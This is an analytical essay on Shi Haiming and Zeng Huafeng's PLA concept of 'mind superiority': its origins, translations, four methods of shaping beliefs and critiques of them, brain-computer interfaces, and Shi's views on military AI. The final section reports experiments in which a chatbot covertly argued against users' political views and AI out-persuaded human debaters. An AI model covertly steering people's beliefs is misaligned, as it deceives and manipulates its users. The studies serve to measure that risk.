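# Shi Haiming on "mind superiority", cognitive warfare and intelligentized war

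## Who Shi Haiming is, and how the idea took shape (2007–2013)

Shi Haiming (石海明) is a Chinese scholar of war and technology who has taught at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Readers outside China know Shi mostly for *Mind Superiority* (制脑权), a book written with a senior colleague, Zeng Huafeng (曾华锋), published in January 2014 and subtitled *The Rules of War and National Security Strategy in the Global Media Age*. Mind superiority means holding the upper hand over what an opponent perceives, believes and decides, and Shi and Zeng wanted China to seize it in future wars. They did not coin the Chinese word and may not have been the first in the PLA to work out the idea, but their book brought it into wide use there.

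When the book came out, Zeng was dean of NUDT's college of humanities and social sciences, and Shi was a lecturer at an NUDT centre for research on defence technology and social development, according to *Neuro Security* (Tsuchiya, 2015), a Japanese comparison of Chinese and American thinking about the military use of brain science. By the time of an undated policy digest, *military AI key to future wars*, Shi had become an associate professor at NUDT and vice director of a youth committee at the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society. The digest likely dates from about 2018, since it refers to a three-year AI action plan, probably the one the Chinese government issued in December 2017. Shi's current post is unclear.

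The gap in rank between a dean and a lecturer matters in working out whose idea this was, because accounts tend to omit Shi. Darbey (2024), in *China and Cognitive Warfare*, an Indian overview, credits Zeng alone with coining the term "national cognitive security" in 2013. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019), in *Cognitive Domain Operations*, credits the term to both Zeng and Shi, citing a 2013 article with both names on it. The joint byline shows that Shi contributed, but not how much.

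Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote both the 2019 article and the study of Chinese psychological warfare that RAND (2023), the American research institute, published, so the two texts count as one source where they agree. They disagree about who published the 2014 book. The 2019 article names the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institute, as does Darbey. RAND names PLA Press, as does Tsuchiya, and that is probably right. The difference matters because the book is by two university teachers, and the academy's imprint would make it look closer to official thinking than it is.

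The works that bear on mind superiority up to early 2014 are few. (Shi's 2019 book on artificial intelligence came out of a later phase.)

| Date | Work | Names on it | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | *From Physical War to Psychological War*, book | Zeng and Shi; Shi's part unconfirmed | Tsuchiya |
| July 2011 | "The Communication of Military Technology: Visual Image, Cognition and War", article | Shi, Zeng | Beauchamp-Mustafaga |
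| May 2013 | "On National Cognitive Space Security Strategy", article | Zeng, Shi | Beauchamp-Mustafaga |
| 31 December 2013 | "Seize Mind Superiority in Future War", newspaper essay | Zeng, Shi | Tsuchiya |
| January 2014 | *Mind Superiority*, book | Zeng, Shi | Tsuchiya |
| 19 February 2014 | "Watch the Contest for Mind Superiority", newspaper essay | Zeng, Shi | Tsuchiya |

### The military vocabulary behind the idea

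Chinese strategists have long described war as a struggle for control of particular spaces. RAND lists three traditional aims: superiority at sea (制海权), in the air (制空权) and in information (制信息权). In each word 制 means "to control", 权 means "power", and the characters between them name what a side wants to control. Putting 脑 ("brain") between them gives 制脑权. A PLA officer would recognize the pattern at once and understand the term as a claim that the mind is as important a place of war as the sea and the sky.

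A 2013 strategy textbook from the Academy of Military Science, which RAND quotes, treats information superiority as the foundation for air and sea superiority, since a force without it will find it hard to organise the fight for either. Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes mind superiority as the next phase in the same evolution. The analogy is looser than the word "superiority" suggests, because an air force can test its control of the air by flying, while there is no equally clear test of whether one country has the upper hand over another's beliefs.

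Information came to the top of the list because PLA theorists think each age has its own form of war. They call the present form informatized war (信息化战争), in which armies organise around information networks and precision weapons. They expect the next form to be intelligentized war (智能化战争), centred on artificial intelligence. As of RAND's 2023 report, the PLA had not publicly and formally adopted the view that intelligentized war had arrived, but its writers discuss it constantly. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng give a recent account in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (2026), an essay published on 24 November in the *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, whose signed essays are not doctrine. In their account, humans still make the judgements of strategy and value, while machines correlate battlefield data in seconds or less, and commanders stop looking for the single best plan and accept one that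 is good enough given the current odds.

"Cognition" in that passage means a commander's own grasp of the battle. Zeng and Shi used the word mainly for something one side does to another, and PLA writing uses both senses. Both have an American source. In 2001 the US Defense Department sent Congress a report on network centric warfare, the doctrine of linking sensors, commanders and weapons through a shared network so that forces can act faster. The report listed a "cognitive domain" alongside the physical and information domains, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces the PLA's use of the phrase to American doctrine of this kind. The first Chinese papers, from 2005, dealt with how commanders think and decide in wartime, with little on the internet and nothing on whole populations.

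PLA authors followed the American texts closely. US joint doctrine of 2006 lists the factors that shape the cognitive dimension of war: leadership, morale, unit cohesion, training, experience, situational awareness and public opinion. In 2017 Zeng and another co-author, Zhu Xueling, defined "cognitive space" (认知空间) in the *PLA Daily* as the realm of perception, belief, values and reasoning, and listed its intangible factors. The items are nearly the same and come in the same order, an overlap that RAND prints without comment. Shi did not sign that essay, but analysts abroad routinely use its definition to explain Shi's book.

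The other root is the PLA's own doctrine of influence, the "three warfares" (三战), which belonged to the political officers who handle morale and propaganda. According to RAND, psychological warfare targets enemy leaders and troops, public opinion warfare targets the wider population and the international community, and legal warfare uses legal frameworks to justify Chinese actions and discredit the adversary's. *高科技戰爭下資訊心理戰之發展*, an article in a journal of Taiwan's defence ministry, dates the formula to the December 2003 revision of the PLA's political work regulations. Tsuchiya finds it in article 17 and argues that the PLA originally directed the three warfares mainly at its own ranks and its own country, although outsiders usually see them as something China does to foreigners. If so, the worry about Chinese minds that runs through Zeng and Shi's writing belongs to the older part of the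 tradition.

### One word, several translations

Each English translation of 制脑权 has its own connotations. In 2019, Beauchamp-Mustafaga used "mind superiority", which parallels "air superiority" and suggests a relative advantage that a side can win or lose. In the RAND report, he preferred "command of the mind", which echoes the naval phrase "command of the sea" and suggests firmer control. RAND adds that "command of cognition" (制认知权) would fit PLA theory better still, and that some Chinese writers have begun to use it.

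Tsuchiya's "Brain Supremacy" keeps the literal "brain" and leads the reader towards neuroscience, Tsuchiya's own subject. "Brain control" is the most misleading translation. As Beauchamp-Mustafaga points out, the PLA also uses the expression in a different sense, for the merging of human and machine, as when a person steers a machine with brain signals. An English reader who doesn't know this may picture a device that takes over people's minds. Gershaneck (2026), in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, goes further and equates the "cognitive dominance" that the Chinese Communist Party seeks with "mind control". That is a judgement on the Party's whole campaign, against Taiwan and at home, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the meaning of the word that Zeng and Shi used.

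"Mind superiority" is a defensible translation. Tsuchiya chose "supremacy" but explains the Chinese term as a state in which one side has the advantage in cognitive space and can operate there without serious interference, which is close to how air forces define air superiority. The methods that Zeng and Shi described in 2014 also support "mind", because they relied mostly on media, history and national symbols, none of which requires acting directly on the nervous system. "Brain" has some basis too, because Zeng and Shi also followed research on brain–computer interfaces with keen interest.

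### Who had the idea first

The term 制脑权 predates its military use. Tsuchiya notes that Zheng Youlin used it as the title of a book published by Xinhua Press in Beijing in 2000, where it meant an upper hand in controlling financial markets. It is unclear whether Zeng and Shi knew the book. Chinese forms words so readily on the pattern 制…权 that they could easily have coined the term independently.

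It is harder to establish who in the PLA had the idea first. RAND thinks that Lu Jixuan, a researcher at the Nanjing Political Institute, was apparently the first to coin the concept, in a 2012 book on "cognitive domain operations in modern warfare", and that Zeng and others borrowed from it. Yet in 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who had not then had access to Lu's book, dated Zeng and Shi's first use of their term to 2011. Both accounts can be true if they concern different terms, since the 2019 note is about "national cognitive security" and Lu's title is about operations in the cognitive domain, the label the PLA later adopted. RAND also cites an October 2011 article by Ju Naiqi on a "new cognition-fighting view" for the information age, so several PLA authors were evidently approaching the same idea within a couple of years. Zeng and Shi stand out because PLA articles cite Lu's book less often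 than theirs.

### From the price of killing to the security of beliefs

The earliest forerunner is the 2007 book *From Physical War to Psychological War*. Tsuchiya credits it to Zeng and Shi, in a summary based on a joint web interview they gave to the *People's Daily* site in March 2014. Because the two answered as one, the interview is weak evidence of what each contributed, and a catalogue entry or title page is needed to confirm Shi's part in the book.

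Its argument, as Tsuchiya reports it, is that modern war rests mainly on physics, and that such "physical war" has three problems: its targets keep changing, its strategic uses are limited, and its price has soared. War is supposed to destroy the enemy and preserve oneself, but since the Second World War nuclear weapons have meant that a country can destroy its enemy only by risking its own survival. Killing one enemy soldier cost $3,000 in Napoleon's day and $6 million by the Gulf War of 1991. The conclusion is that strategists need to get away from the physical model altogether.

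The nuclear half of this argument is familiar and sound. The cost figures prove less than they seem to. The book gives no source for them and doesn't say whether they account for inflation. Cost per enemy killed is also an odd measure for the Gulf War, because the coalition's aim was to drive an army from Kuwait. An expensive campaign that kills relatively few people may still be succeeding. Even so, the book supplied a lasting motive to look for a cheaper way to the same political end if force is becoming ruinous or self-defeating.

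The July 2011 article, "The Communication of Military Technology: Visual Image, Cognition and War", linked the public image of weapons to what people come to believe about war. Shi's name came first, which proves little by itself but is the best documentary sign that Shi was more than the dean's assistant. The article appeared in the social science journal of a civilian university in Changsha, not in the army's doctrinal press. The pair were still writing about images in February 2014, when they told *PLA Daily* readers that Hollywood films shape how foreigners picture the American soldier.

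Tsuchiya identifies a second American influence in a 2012 article by Zeng, Shi and others, which cites *Mind Wars*, a book on brain science and the military by Jonathan Moreno of the University of Pennsylvania. Tsuchiya judges that Moreno's book strongly influenced their concept, but one citation is weak evidence of a strong influence. It does show that they were reading about neuroscience before they published the book on mind superiority, which helps to explain why they used the word "brain" when most of their examples concerned television and the press.

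In the May 2013 article "On National Cognitive Space Security Strategy", Zeng and Shi turned from how to win with bearable losses, the subject of the 2007 book, to how a state can protect its own people's beliefs from an adversary. They published it in a journal for the PLA's political officers, who were responsible for this protection. Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats the article as the first full statement of their concept and places it at the start of a defensive phase in PLA thinking, from 2013 to 2016. The fear in this phase was that the United States would use the internet, and later social media, to undermine Communist Party rule. That fear had been growing since the Iranian protests of 2009, after which a Chinese defence newspaper warned about "cyber subversion".

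Beauchamp-Mustafaga also credits Zeng and Shi with being the first in the PLA to show a wide audience that the internet could sway public opinion across a whole nation. A journal of political work probably could not have reached that audience, but on 31 December 2013 the two published their argument in the *PLA Daily*, with 制脑权 in the headline. The book followed within weeks.

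## The case for mind superiority in the 2014 book and essays

Zeng and Shi explained their book to a wider public in the first half of 2014. After the *PLA Daily* essays of 31 December and 19 February, they answered questions on 27 March on the Strong Nation Forum, the discussion site of the Party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*. On 16 June Zeng gave the *PLA Daily* an interview without Shi, under almost the same headline as the December essay. The March interview sets out the whole argument, and Tsuchiya paraphrases it at length in Japanese. RAND translates passages from the book's opening pages.

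Shi has been left out of the credit for four methods of winning mind superiority. Beauchamp-Mustafaga took the list from Zeng's solo interview and attributed it to Zeng alone, and RAND repeats the attribution. But Zeng and Shi had publicly presented the same four methods together in March, before the interview, though that doesn't show who thought of them.

### Why fight over minds at all

Zeng and Shi started from the argument, which Tsuchiya traces to their 2007 book, that physical war has become too expensive and, with nuclear weapons, close to suicidal. This is an incomplete reason for moving to another kind of war, because it leaves out what the alternative would cost. Tsuchiya reports no figure for the cost of changing a population's beliefs, and Zeng and Shi themselves say that the effort goes on for decades.

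They said that high-tech wars since 1991 have had clear political and psychological aims and strict limits on the use of force. During the Gulf War, the American military held more than 70 press conferences and showed film of guided bombs hitting buildings, which stunned viewers around the world. Before the Iraq War of 2003, it used weapons tests and exercises to frighten the Iraqis. Once the war began, it fired more than 300 cruise missiles, which threw Iraq's forces into confusion and broke their will to resist.

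These examples support the modest claim that armies now fight with an audience in mind, but they are poor evidence that a country can leave physical war behind. The film impressed people because the bombs were real, and the missiles wore down Iraqi morale by destroying targets. The effect also didn't last, since insurgents fought the occupation for years after the Iraqi army collapsed.

Zeng and Shi then divided informatized war into three spaces: natural space (land, sea, air and outer space), technological space (the internet) and cognitive space (the human mind and spirit). Two PLA officers, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, had already made a similar division in *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), into natural spaces, social spaces (psychology among them) and a technological space connecting the two. Tsuchiya, who quotes the passage, regards mind superiority as one form of unrestricted warfare.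 The American division into physical, information and cognitive domains is about as close to Zeng and Shi's.

Zeng and Shi ranked cognitive space highest. In their view, a side needs the initiative and "discourse power" (话语权), roughly the ability to set the terms in which others talk about a conflict. If it can then take mind superiority from its opponent without sending soldiers into battle, it has reached the highest level of informatized war. They supported this with the ancient Chinese maxim that the best victory is one won without fighting.

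This ranking depends on the assumption, which they seem not to defend, that fighting matters only as a way of changing what the enemy decides. That is often true, but the coalition did not need to change Saddam Hussein's mind about Kuwait to drive his army out of it, and a navy that has lost its ships cannot invade an island whatever its admirals believe. PLA writers have since allowed for this. In *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Naganuma (2025) finds two goals in their essays on cognitive domain operations, the PLA's later term for influencing how an adversary thinks. One is to make the enemy submit without a fight, and the other is to make victory certain with a little fighting. The essays stress the contribution to military victory, a more ordinary ambition than replacing battle.

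### Four methods and their examples

Steering perception comes first on the list. Zeng and Shi defined it as influencing people's psychology in order to control the purposes they act on, and thought that it could work on a single person, a group or a whole country. They borrowed six tools from the American futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler:

- accusing the other side of atrocities, truthfully or not
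- exaggerating what is at stake
- turning the enemy into a demon
- dividing the world into friends and enemies, with no room between
- claiming to act for God
- spreading propaganda that discredits the other side's propaganda

Their example was Ukraine, where President Viktor Yanukovych had lost power a month before the March interview. Tsuchiya reports them as saying that Western states had steered Ukrainian perceptions from the first street demonstrations, and that this was a very important cause of the violence and the change of government. In their account, the West had seized on the government's policy mistakes and on a measure that strengthened the president's powers, attacking both through the internet, the press and politicians' statements.

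This account mostly describes political criticism, and the Tofflers' six tools are hard to find in it. It also assumes that there was something to criticize. The protests began in November 2013, when Yanukovych's government suspended plans to sign an association agreement with the European Union, and they grew after riot police beat demonstrators in Kyiv. Western politicians encouraged the protesters, some in person. Russia was also pressing Ukraine, first with trade restrictions and then with the offer of a $15 billion loan, and it had annexed Crimea nine days before Zeng and Shi spoke. Tsuchiya's summary of their example mentions none of this. Outside powers plainly competed for influence in Ukraine, but that is very different from one of them controlling what Ukrainians thought.

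The next method is to sever or distort historical memory. Zeng and Shi argued that people's thinking is bound up with a shared past, and that if propaganda cuts this connection, they lose their attachment to the country and become open to "mistaken" ideas. Their example was Chinese television dramas about the war with Japan, which gave resistance heroes superhuman powers when they were in fact ordinary people in a war crueller than viewers could imagine. The complaint is fair, but the people at fault were Chinese producers who wanted entertainment and profit. The example therefore shows how a society may lose hold of its history without a foreign enemy being involved.

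The worry was close to official policy. The Party calls accounts of the past that undermine its own "historical nihilism", and Darbey notes that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for resistance to it since taking power in late 2012. According to China Brief's *Battling Nihilism* (2025), the Party fears that historical nihilism could lead to public distrust and eventually to a Soviet-style collapse.

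Another method was changing how people think, and Zeng and Shi's main example was the Soviet collapse. They believed that each nation has its own habits of thought. The Chinese, they said, value tradition and balance, while Westerners reason from principles. They also believed that elites lead the rest of society, so an adversary who plants a "virus program" in the elite can lead a whole people to absurd conclusions. In their account, the West influenced Soviet economists late in the Cold War, and these economists filled the media with articles in favour of a market economy. The Soviet people then gave up their social system and national culture to embrace a Western "new era", and the country broke up.

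In the passages of the book that RAND translates, Zeng and Shi go further and describe the Soviet collapse as a "quiet war" that was "carefully planned, arranged, and launched by the United States". They say long manipulation had emptied words such as "country" and "nation" of their meaning and left people in "deep nihilism". Other Chinese military writers had already been saying similar things. According to RAND, PLA texts trace the idea of "strategic psychological warfare" to Chinese researchers in the 1990s who were trying to describe the Soviet collapse, the changes in Eastern Europe and the Gulf War. In 2013 China's National Defense University produced a film, *Silent Contest*, on the American role in the Soviet collapse. Zeng and Shi were therefore applying a view that their institution already held, so their agreement with it adds little evidence that it is correct.

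The historical evidence contradicts them, at least on planning and control. The United States broadcast to Soviet citizens for decades and wanted to weaken Communist rule. But Soviet citizens would have felt the shortages, the war in Afghanistan and the fall in oil revenue without American propaganda. Soviet economists had already argued over profit incentives in *Pravda* in 1962. Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship for his own reasons, national movements in the Baltic republics wanted independence, and the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union in December 1991. Four months earlier, President George H. W. Bush had gone to Kyiv and warned Ukrainians against "suicidal nationalism", which is hard to reconcile with an American plan to break up the country.

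China is a counterexample to the part about economists. Its economists had argued for markets throughout the 1980s, and the Party stayed in power after making a "socialist market economy" its official goal in 1992. If the same ideas brought down one Communist state and helped to enrich another, something other than the ideas must explain much of the difference.

The fourth method is attacking symbols. Zeng and Shi counted clothes, anniversaries, monuments, ceremonies and heroes among the symbols that hold a nation together, and mentioned the Zhongshan suit, better known abroad as the Mao suit, that Xi wore on a visit to France. They argued that someone who can mock great figures and reverse right and wrong in public may gradually cause a people to lose its sense of identity. Tsuchiya reports no case in which an attack on symbols had this result, so the method is the least developed of the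 four. Zeng and Shi also approved of China's then-recent decision to create a memorial day for the Nanjing massacre of 1937, which shows that they expected governments to build up symbols as well as defend them.

### A war without borders or an end

Zeng and Shi described three features of cognitive space, the first being that it has no borders. A state can tell when a foreign ship enters its waters, but nobody can draw a border around public opinion or ideology. The weapon is what they called spiritual information, as distinct from physical information, and it spreads everywhere through language, culture and media. They admitted that information on the internet is hard to control and often hard to classify as useful or harmful.

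A country can also manipulate cognitive space by choosing what to publicize, building an image that people absorb without noticing. In the February essay, Zeng and Shi said that the word "film" makes people think of Hollywood, "basketball" of the NBA and "American soldier" of *Saving Private Ryan*. In March they added that displays of weapons make the US military look invincible. Most readers will recognize these associations, but Zeng and Shi's argument requires the influence to extend to political views. A person can think of the NBA whenever basketball comes up and still dislike American foreign policy.

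The remaining feature is duration. The Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars ended because no country can supply men and material for ever, but a struggle over ideology can go on indefinitely without gunfire. Zeng and Shi dated the Western campaign for peaceful subversion to the 1950s and said cultural exchange had carried Western values into the Soviet bloc. They saw the same thing happening in China through American visitor programmes, Fulbright training centres and foundations that paid for large numbers of Chinese students to go abroad.

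These features make the theory very difficult to test. If the attack has no border and no end, and if a scholarship can be part of it, then almost any contact with foreigners counts as evidence that it is under way. The theory can explain protest at home as a sign that the attack is working, and calm as a sign only that it has not worked yet. It also drops the distinction, important to most people, between persuading someone openly and deceiving them. Zeng and Shi offered no way to tell whether a student who comes home from Boston preferring elections was manipulated or compared two systems and made up their own mind.

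RAND reports that on the book's first page they called the cognitive domain both old and young, old because psychological warfare had always taken place there and young because the major militaries had only recently become interested in it. They deliberately defined the contest in this domain broadly, including American public diplomacy and strategic communication as well as Russian media warfare, though many governments would describe public diplomacy as explaining themselves to foreigners.

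### A warning about America, and what China should do

Much of the book's argument for seizing superiority concerns China's weakness. Zeng and Shi wrote in March that the United States was pursuing "cultural hegemonism" alongside its military and economic power, and trying to make American culture the world's culture in the name of globalization. China did not control the internet, and although Washington had offered to give up its part in managing the network after the revelations about PRISM, an American surveillance programme, they doubted that anything would change soon. China was also behind in technology. In his ancient treatise on war, Sunzi told commanders to weigh five things before fighting: moral cause, timing, terrain, generals and regulations. Zeng and Shi thought that even an army favoured by all five would now struggle to win without a technological advantage.

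Their advice followed from these weaknesses. China should make its people aware of the cultural conflict, take in what is useful from other cultures while strengthening its own creativity, join in governing the internet worldwide, and keep up with the most advanced research. Darbey gives a similar list of five measures under Zeng's name, without identifying the text it comes from. China should

1. strengthen its ideals and hold to its ideological position;
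2. guard against historical nihilism and build national self-confidence;
3. find its cultural identity in the collision with the West;
4. take part in the global governance of cyberspace and build a network security system to match its needs;
5. set up a system of research on cognitive defence, with the technology and leadership to support it.

Little here is a plan for influencing foreigners, and the PLA turned to offence only later. Others in the military also read the idea as a warning. In April 2014 a *PLA Daily* writer named Wu predicted that new media such as the chat app WeChat would be used to take mind superiority away from China by telling soldiers that the army should belong to the nation instead of the Party. Tsuchiya, who cites the article, notes that the authorities began a month-long crackdown on illegal activity in chat apps at the end of May. Nothing links the crackdown to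 the article or the book, but the idea suited people who wanted tighter control at home.

Tsuchiya argues that the concept is distinctive because it blames all of China's own problems on the thinking of the West, especially the United States. This is largely right about how Zeng and Shi treated political discontent. In the Soviet and Ukrainian cases, they noticed domestic failings only as openings for foreigners. But "all" is too strong, since they blamed the West mainly where they would otherwise have had to blame a government. They blamed Chinese television for the war dramas and were frank about China's technological lag.

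The book's warning reappeared in a later Xinhua Institute report on American "cognitive warfare". The institute accused the United States of trying to "colonize" minds around the world to create conflict and even topple governments, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Decoding Beijing's 'Colonization of the Mind' Narrative*. Tsuchiya had pointed out in 2015 that the same charge could be made against China, which might use a cultural hegemonism of its own to win mind superiority over others.

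### Whether anyone can command a mind

A hostile state that sets out to use all four methods may still not get what 制脑权 seems to promise. Deimantas Steponavicius, a strategist who spent three decades in British government service, makes this objection in *Cognitive Domain Operations and the Limits of 'Mind Superiority'*, an August 2026 essay in HSToday. People sort new facts through categories they already hold, which Steponavicius calls a filter. An outsider can study the filter and feed it, but "command" implies complete and lasting control, and people sooner or later reconsider when they meet facts that their categories cannot absorb.

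Steponavicius illustrates the point with an episode from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Zhuge Liang, holding a city with hardly any troops, opens the gates and sits on the wall playing a zither. The enemy general, Sima Yi, knows Zhuge Liang is cunning, suspects a trap and withdraws. Zhuge Liang has briefly turned Sima Yi's caution against him without seizing his mind.

The modern cases are Taiwan, where voters elected Lai Ching-te president in 2024 despite a Chinese campaign against him, and the Philippines, which became more openly confrontational towards Beijing while Chinese disinformation was circulating. Both are good evidence against control. They are weaker evidence about influence, because nobody knows how Taiwan would have voted without the campaign. Lai won with about 40 per cent of the vote against two opponents, and his party lost its majority in the legislature. In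 the HSToday essay, Steponavicius grants that the cases don't settle whether command is possible, and warns against taking comfort from them while China's capabilities are growing.

Zeng and Shi could reasonably reply that superiority is relative, although this argument is reconstructed from their premises and neither Tsuchiya nor RAND reports them making it. An air force with air superiority still loses aircraft, and on Tsuchiya's definition a side with mind superiority needs only an advantage and enough freedom to use it. Without controlling anyone's beliefs, it can exploit an existing grievance at the right moment, so that a rival government hesitates or loses support when it most needs it. The story of the empty city also supports them, because Zhuge Liang kept the city without controlling Sima Yi's mind.

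The reply works well for deceiving a general and much less well for the larger ambitions of 2014. Confusing a general for an afternoon can save a city, but Zeng and Shi were writing about values, national identity and the survival of political systems, where an effect has to last for years. Also, if foreigners mostly exploit existing grievances, as the reply implies, then the Soviet and Ukrainian governments bore much of the responsibility for their own fall, and the United States can't have been solely responsible for either. The obvious defence would then be to give people fewer grievances, which is not among the five measures Darbey lists.

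## Brain science and artificial intelligence in Shi's writing

Jonathan Moreno's *Mind Wars*, which Zeng and Shi cited in 2012, was first published in 2006. It discusses how brain imaging and related technologies could serve national security and recounts the US government's long interest in behavioural science. Tsuchiya thinks Moreno strongly influenced Zeng and Shi. If so, the influence shows more in the research they followed than in their four methods, none of which needs a laboratory.

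Zeng and Shi discussed the research near the end of their joint interview of March 2014. They pointed to the 2009 film *Avatar*, in which people use a link between brain and computer to control artificial bodies on another world. The Berggruen Institute's *Brain-Computer Interface and Future Society* also treats the film as a popular picture of this technology. Zeng and Shi expected that in future wars brains and computers would be connected, exchange information and allow control from a distance, though they admitted that such a war was beyond their imagination. They also said that progress in fields such as polymers, nanotechnology, biotechnology, information science and cognitive science was already reaching into the human brain.

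Their evidence was American and rather thin. They had read that the US military was putting more effort into this research and that a deputy head of the Defense Department had mentioned progress in it. Tsuchiya could not trace that remark. They also discussed technology for making information influential, which they considered very important for winning mind superiority but little noticed. They said the Pentagon had openly reported that research in this area had grown for ten years. Tsuchiya's paraphrase does not make clear whether they meant neuroscience, the psychology of advertising or something else.

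### What a brain–computer interface does

When a person picks up a cup, the brain turns the intention into signals, nerves carry the signals to the arm, and muscles contract. A brain–computer interface bypasses the nerves and muscles, as Li Xu (2024) explains in *脑机接口的技术与伦理迷思*, an article in a Chinese life sciences journal. Electrodes pick up the brain's electrical activity, software works out which action the person intends, and a machine carries it out. Li describes a patient, paralysed for 14 years, who received an implant called NEO from a team at two Beijing universities. After simple training, the patient could drink water by thinking about it.

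Software is the hard part of a brain-computer interface, because a single neuron's firing means little outside the pattern across many neurons. That is why artificial intelligence matters so much in *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), a paper published by MIT on interfaces that both read from the brain and write to it. The paper focuses mainly on medical uses. Reading can restore communication to people who cannot speak. Writing means stimulating the nervous system, and in a "closed loop" the device adjusts the stimulation according to the activity it has just recorded.

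The two-way exchange that Zeng and Shi imagined therefore has a real but modest counterpart. Installing a political belief would be much harder than adjusting a patient's stimulation, because an engineer would need to know how a particular brain stores that belief and how to change it without disturbing everything else.

### Media, machines and damage to the brain

Readers of this literature often merge three claims that need separate evidence: that media can change what people believe, that machines can connect to brains, and that a weapon can physically disrupt a brain. A patient's use of a brain-connected machine to drink does not show that Hollywood can change a soldier's loyalties, and a weapon that makes people dizzy would not show that anyone can choose their opinions for them.

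Zeng and Shi made the claim about media throughout their essays and book. They made the claim about machines in the joint interview, both as a forecast and as a reason for China to follow the science. Tsuchiya does not report that they proposed physically disrupting anyone's brain. Their remark about science reaching into the brain comes closest, but they said only that they were paying close attention.

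Tsuchiya takes the idea of physical disruption from American authors. In 1998 Timothy Thomas, a military analyst, argued in "The Mind Has No Firewall" that the body processes information much as a computer does, so an enemy could deceive, jam or destroy it, or feed it false data. He had in mind energy weapons and mind-altering weapons. Zack Lynch, in a 2009 book on the "neuro revolution", predicted that soldiers would take performance enhancers and fight with technology for manipulating memory. A reader who sees these passages beside an account of 制脑权, a term that literally includes "brain", could easily attribute Thomas's and Lynch's ideas to Shi.

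### American technology and a Chinese concept

In 2015 Tsuchiya concluded that the United States had started its work on the brain with technology, while China had started with a concept. The US Defense Department funded much of the important research, chiefly through DARPA, its agency for advanced projects. American scientific committees had also reported on how neuroscience might develop over the next twenty years and how the army could use it. Tsuchiya expected Chinese brain research to catch up with the concept before long.

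This was a fair reading of what each country had published, though little evidence supports the part about China. To show that China's defence industry was advancing, Tsuchiya cites a Beijing exhibition of July 2015, where the new exhibits included a four-legged robot and a microwave weapon for riot control. The microwave weapon resembled one that the Americans had demonstrated in 2007, which drives people away by heating their skin. Neither exhibit is evidence about Chinese brain research, and a secret programme would be unlikely to appear at an exhibition.

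The contrast is also less true now. The NEO implant shows that Chinese teams can build working brain-computer interfaces, although it is a medical device and does not show that anyone has connected such research to Zeng and Shi's theory. The Americans, meanwhile, now have a concept of their own. In *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, published by the US National Defense University, Giordano and Schmidle (2026) call the brain a battlespace, much as Zeng and Shi had called the mind one. They discuss competing narratives and existing beliefs alongside neurotechnology, and say that the new tools are expanding the ability to assess cognition and "potentially" to influence it. The qualification matters because measuring how people react is much easier than changing what they think.

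### Shi on artificial intelligence

Shi's work on artificial intelligence came later, with a different co-author, Jia Zhenzhen (贾珍珍). They published *Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Future Warfare* in 2019. The text and reviews of it are hard to find outside China, and the title alone doesn't show which changes they expected or whether they linked those changes to mind superiority.

A short statement from about 2018 is the clearest evidence of Shi's own view. According to *military AI key to future wars*, a digest by the research firm China Policy, Shi said that AI would dominate the drive to make the military "smart", and described it as a cluster of technologies that would upgrade the entire military chain. On this view, AI is a range of tools rather than a single new weapon. It would include both a program that sorts satellite images and one that schedules repairs, since each improves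 a different link in the chain.

It is easy to read too much into the remark because China Policy follows it with views that Shi may share but that it does not attribute to Shi. An unnamed expert told Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, that AI would change the theory, organisation and conduct of war, and that China should use the opportunity to "overtake on the bend", a racing metaphor for passing a rival when the course changes. The same newspaper predicted joint decisions by humans and machines, and wars between linked systems with intelligent weapons as a main force. It also called for common AI standards for civilian and military use. China Military Online, a PLA news site, added that progress depends on mindset as well as technology.

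Shi's comments on AI concern an army's own equipment and organisation. They have no evident connection with the beliefs of a foreign population, so they are weak evidence that Shi moved from mind superiority to AI as a tool of mass persuasion. Shi's views on the dangers of military AI, and on how far humans should keep control of it, are also unclear. No essay by Shi on either subject from 2020 to 2026 has been found, though such essays may have appeared in Chinese military journals and not circulated elsewhere.

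### Does influence work better when nobody notices it?

However, AI offers a way to test part of the 2014 theory. Zeng and Shi held that films, television and online publicity shape people without their awareness. Researchers cannot randomly assign the films a population grows up with, but they can randomly assign people to a chatbot with a hidden purpose.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert and open persuasion by chatbots on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a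 yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This counts against the idea that unnoticed influence is especially powerful, though by less than the gap between 1 and 21 suggests. The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, so its users may have met few arguments, while everyone in the open conversation met many in quick succession. The experiment therefore can't show that a hidden argument is weaker than an open one of the same length. It does show that a persuader who stays unnoticed by waiting for an opening may achieve little.

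AI can change people's minds through open argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent were in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

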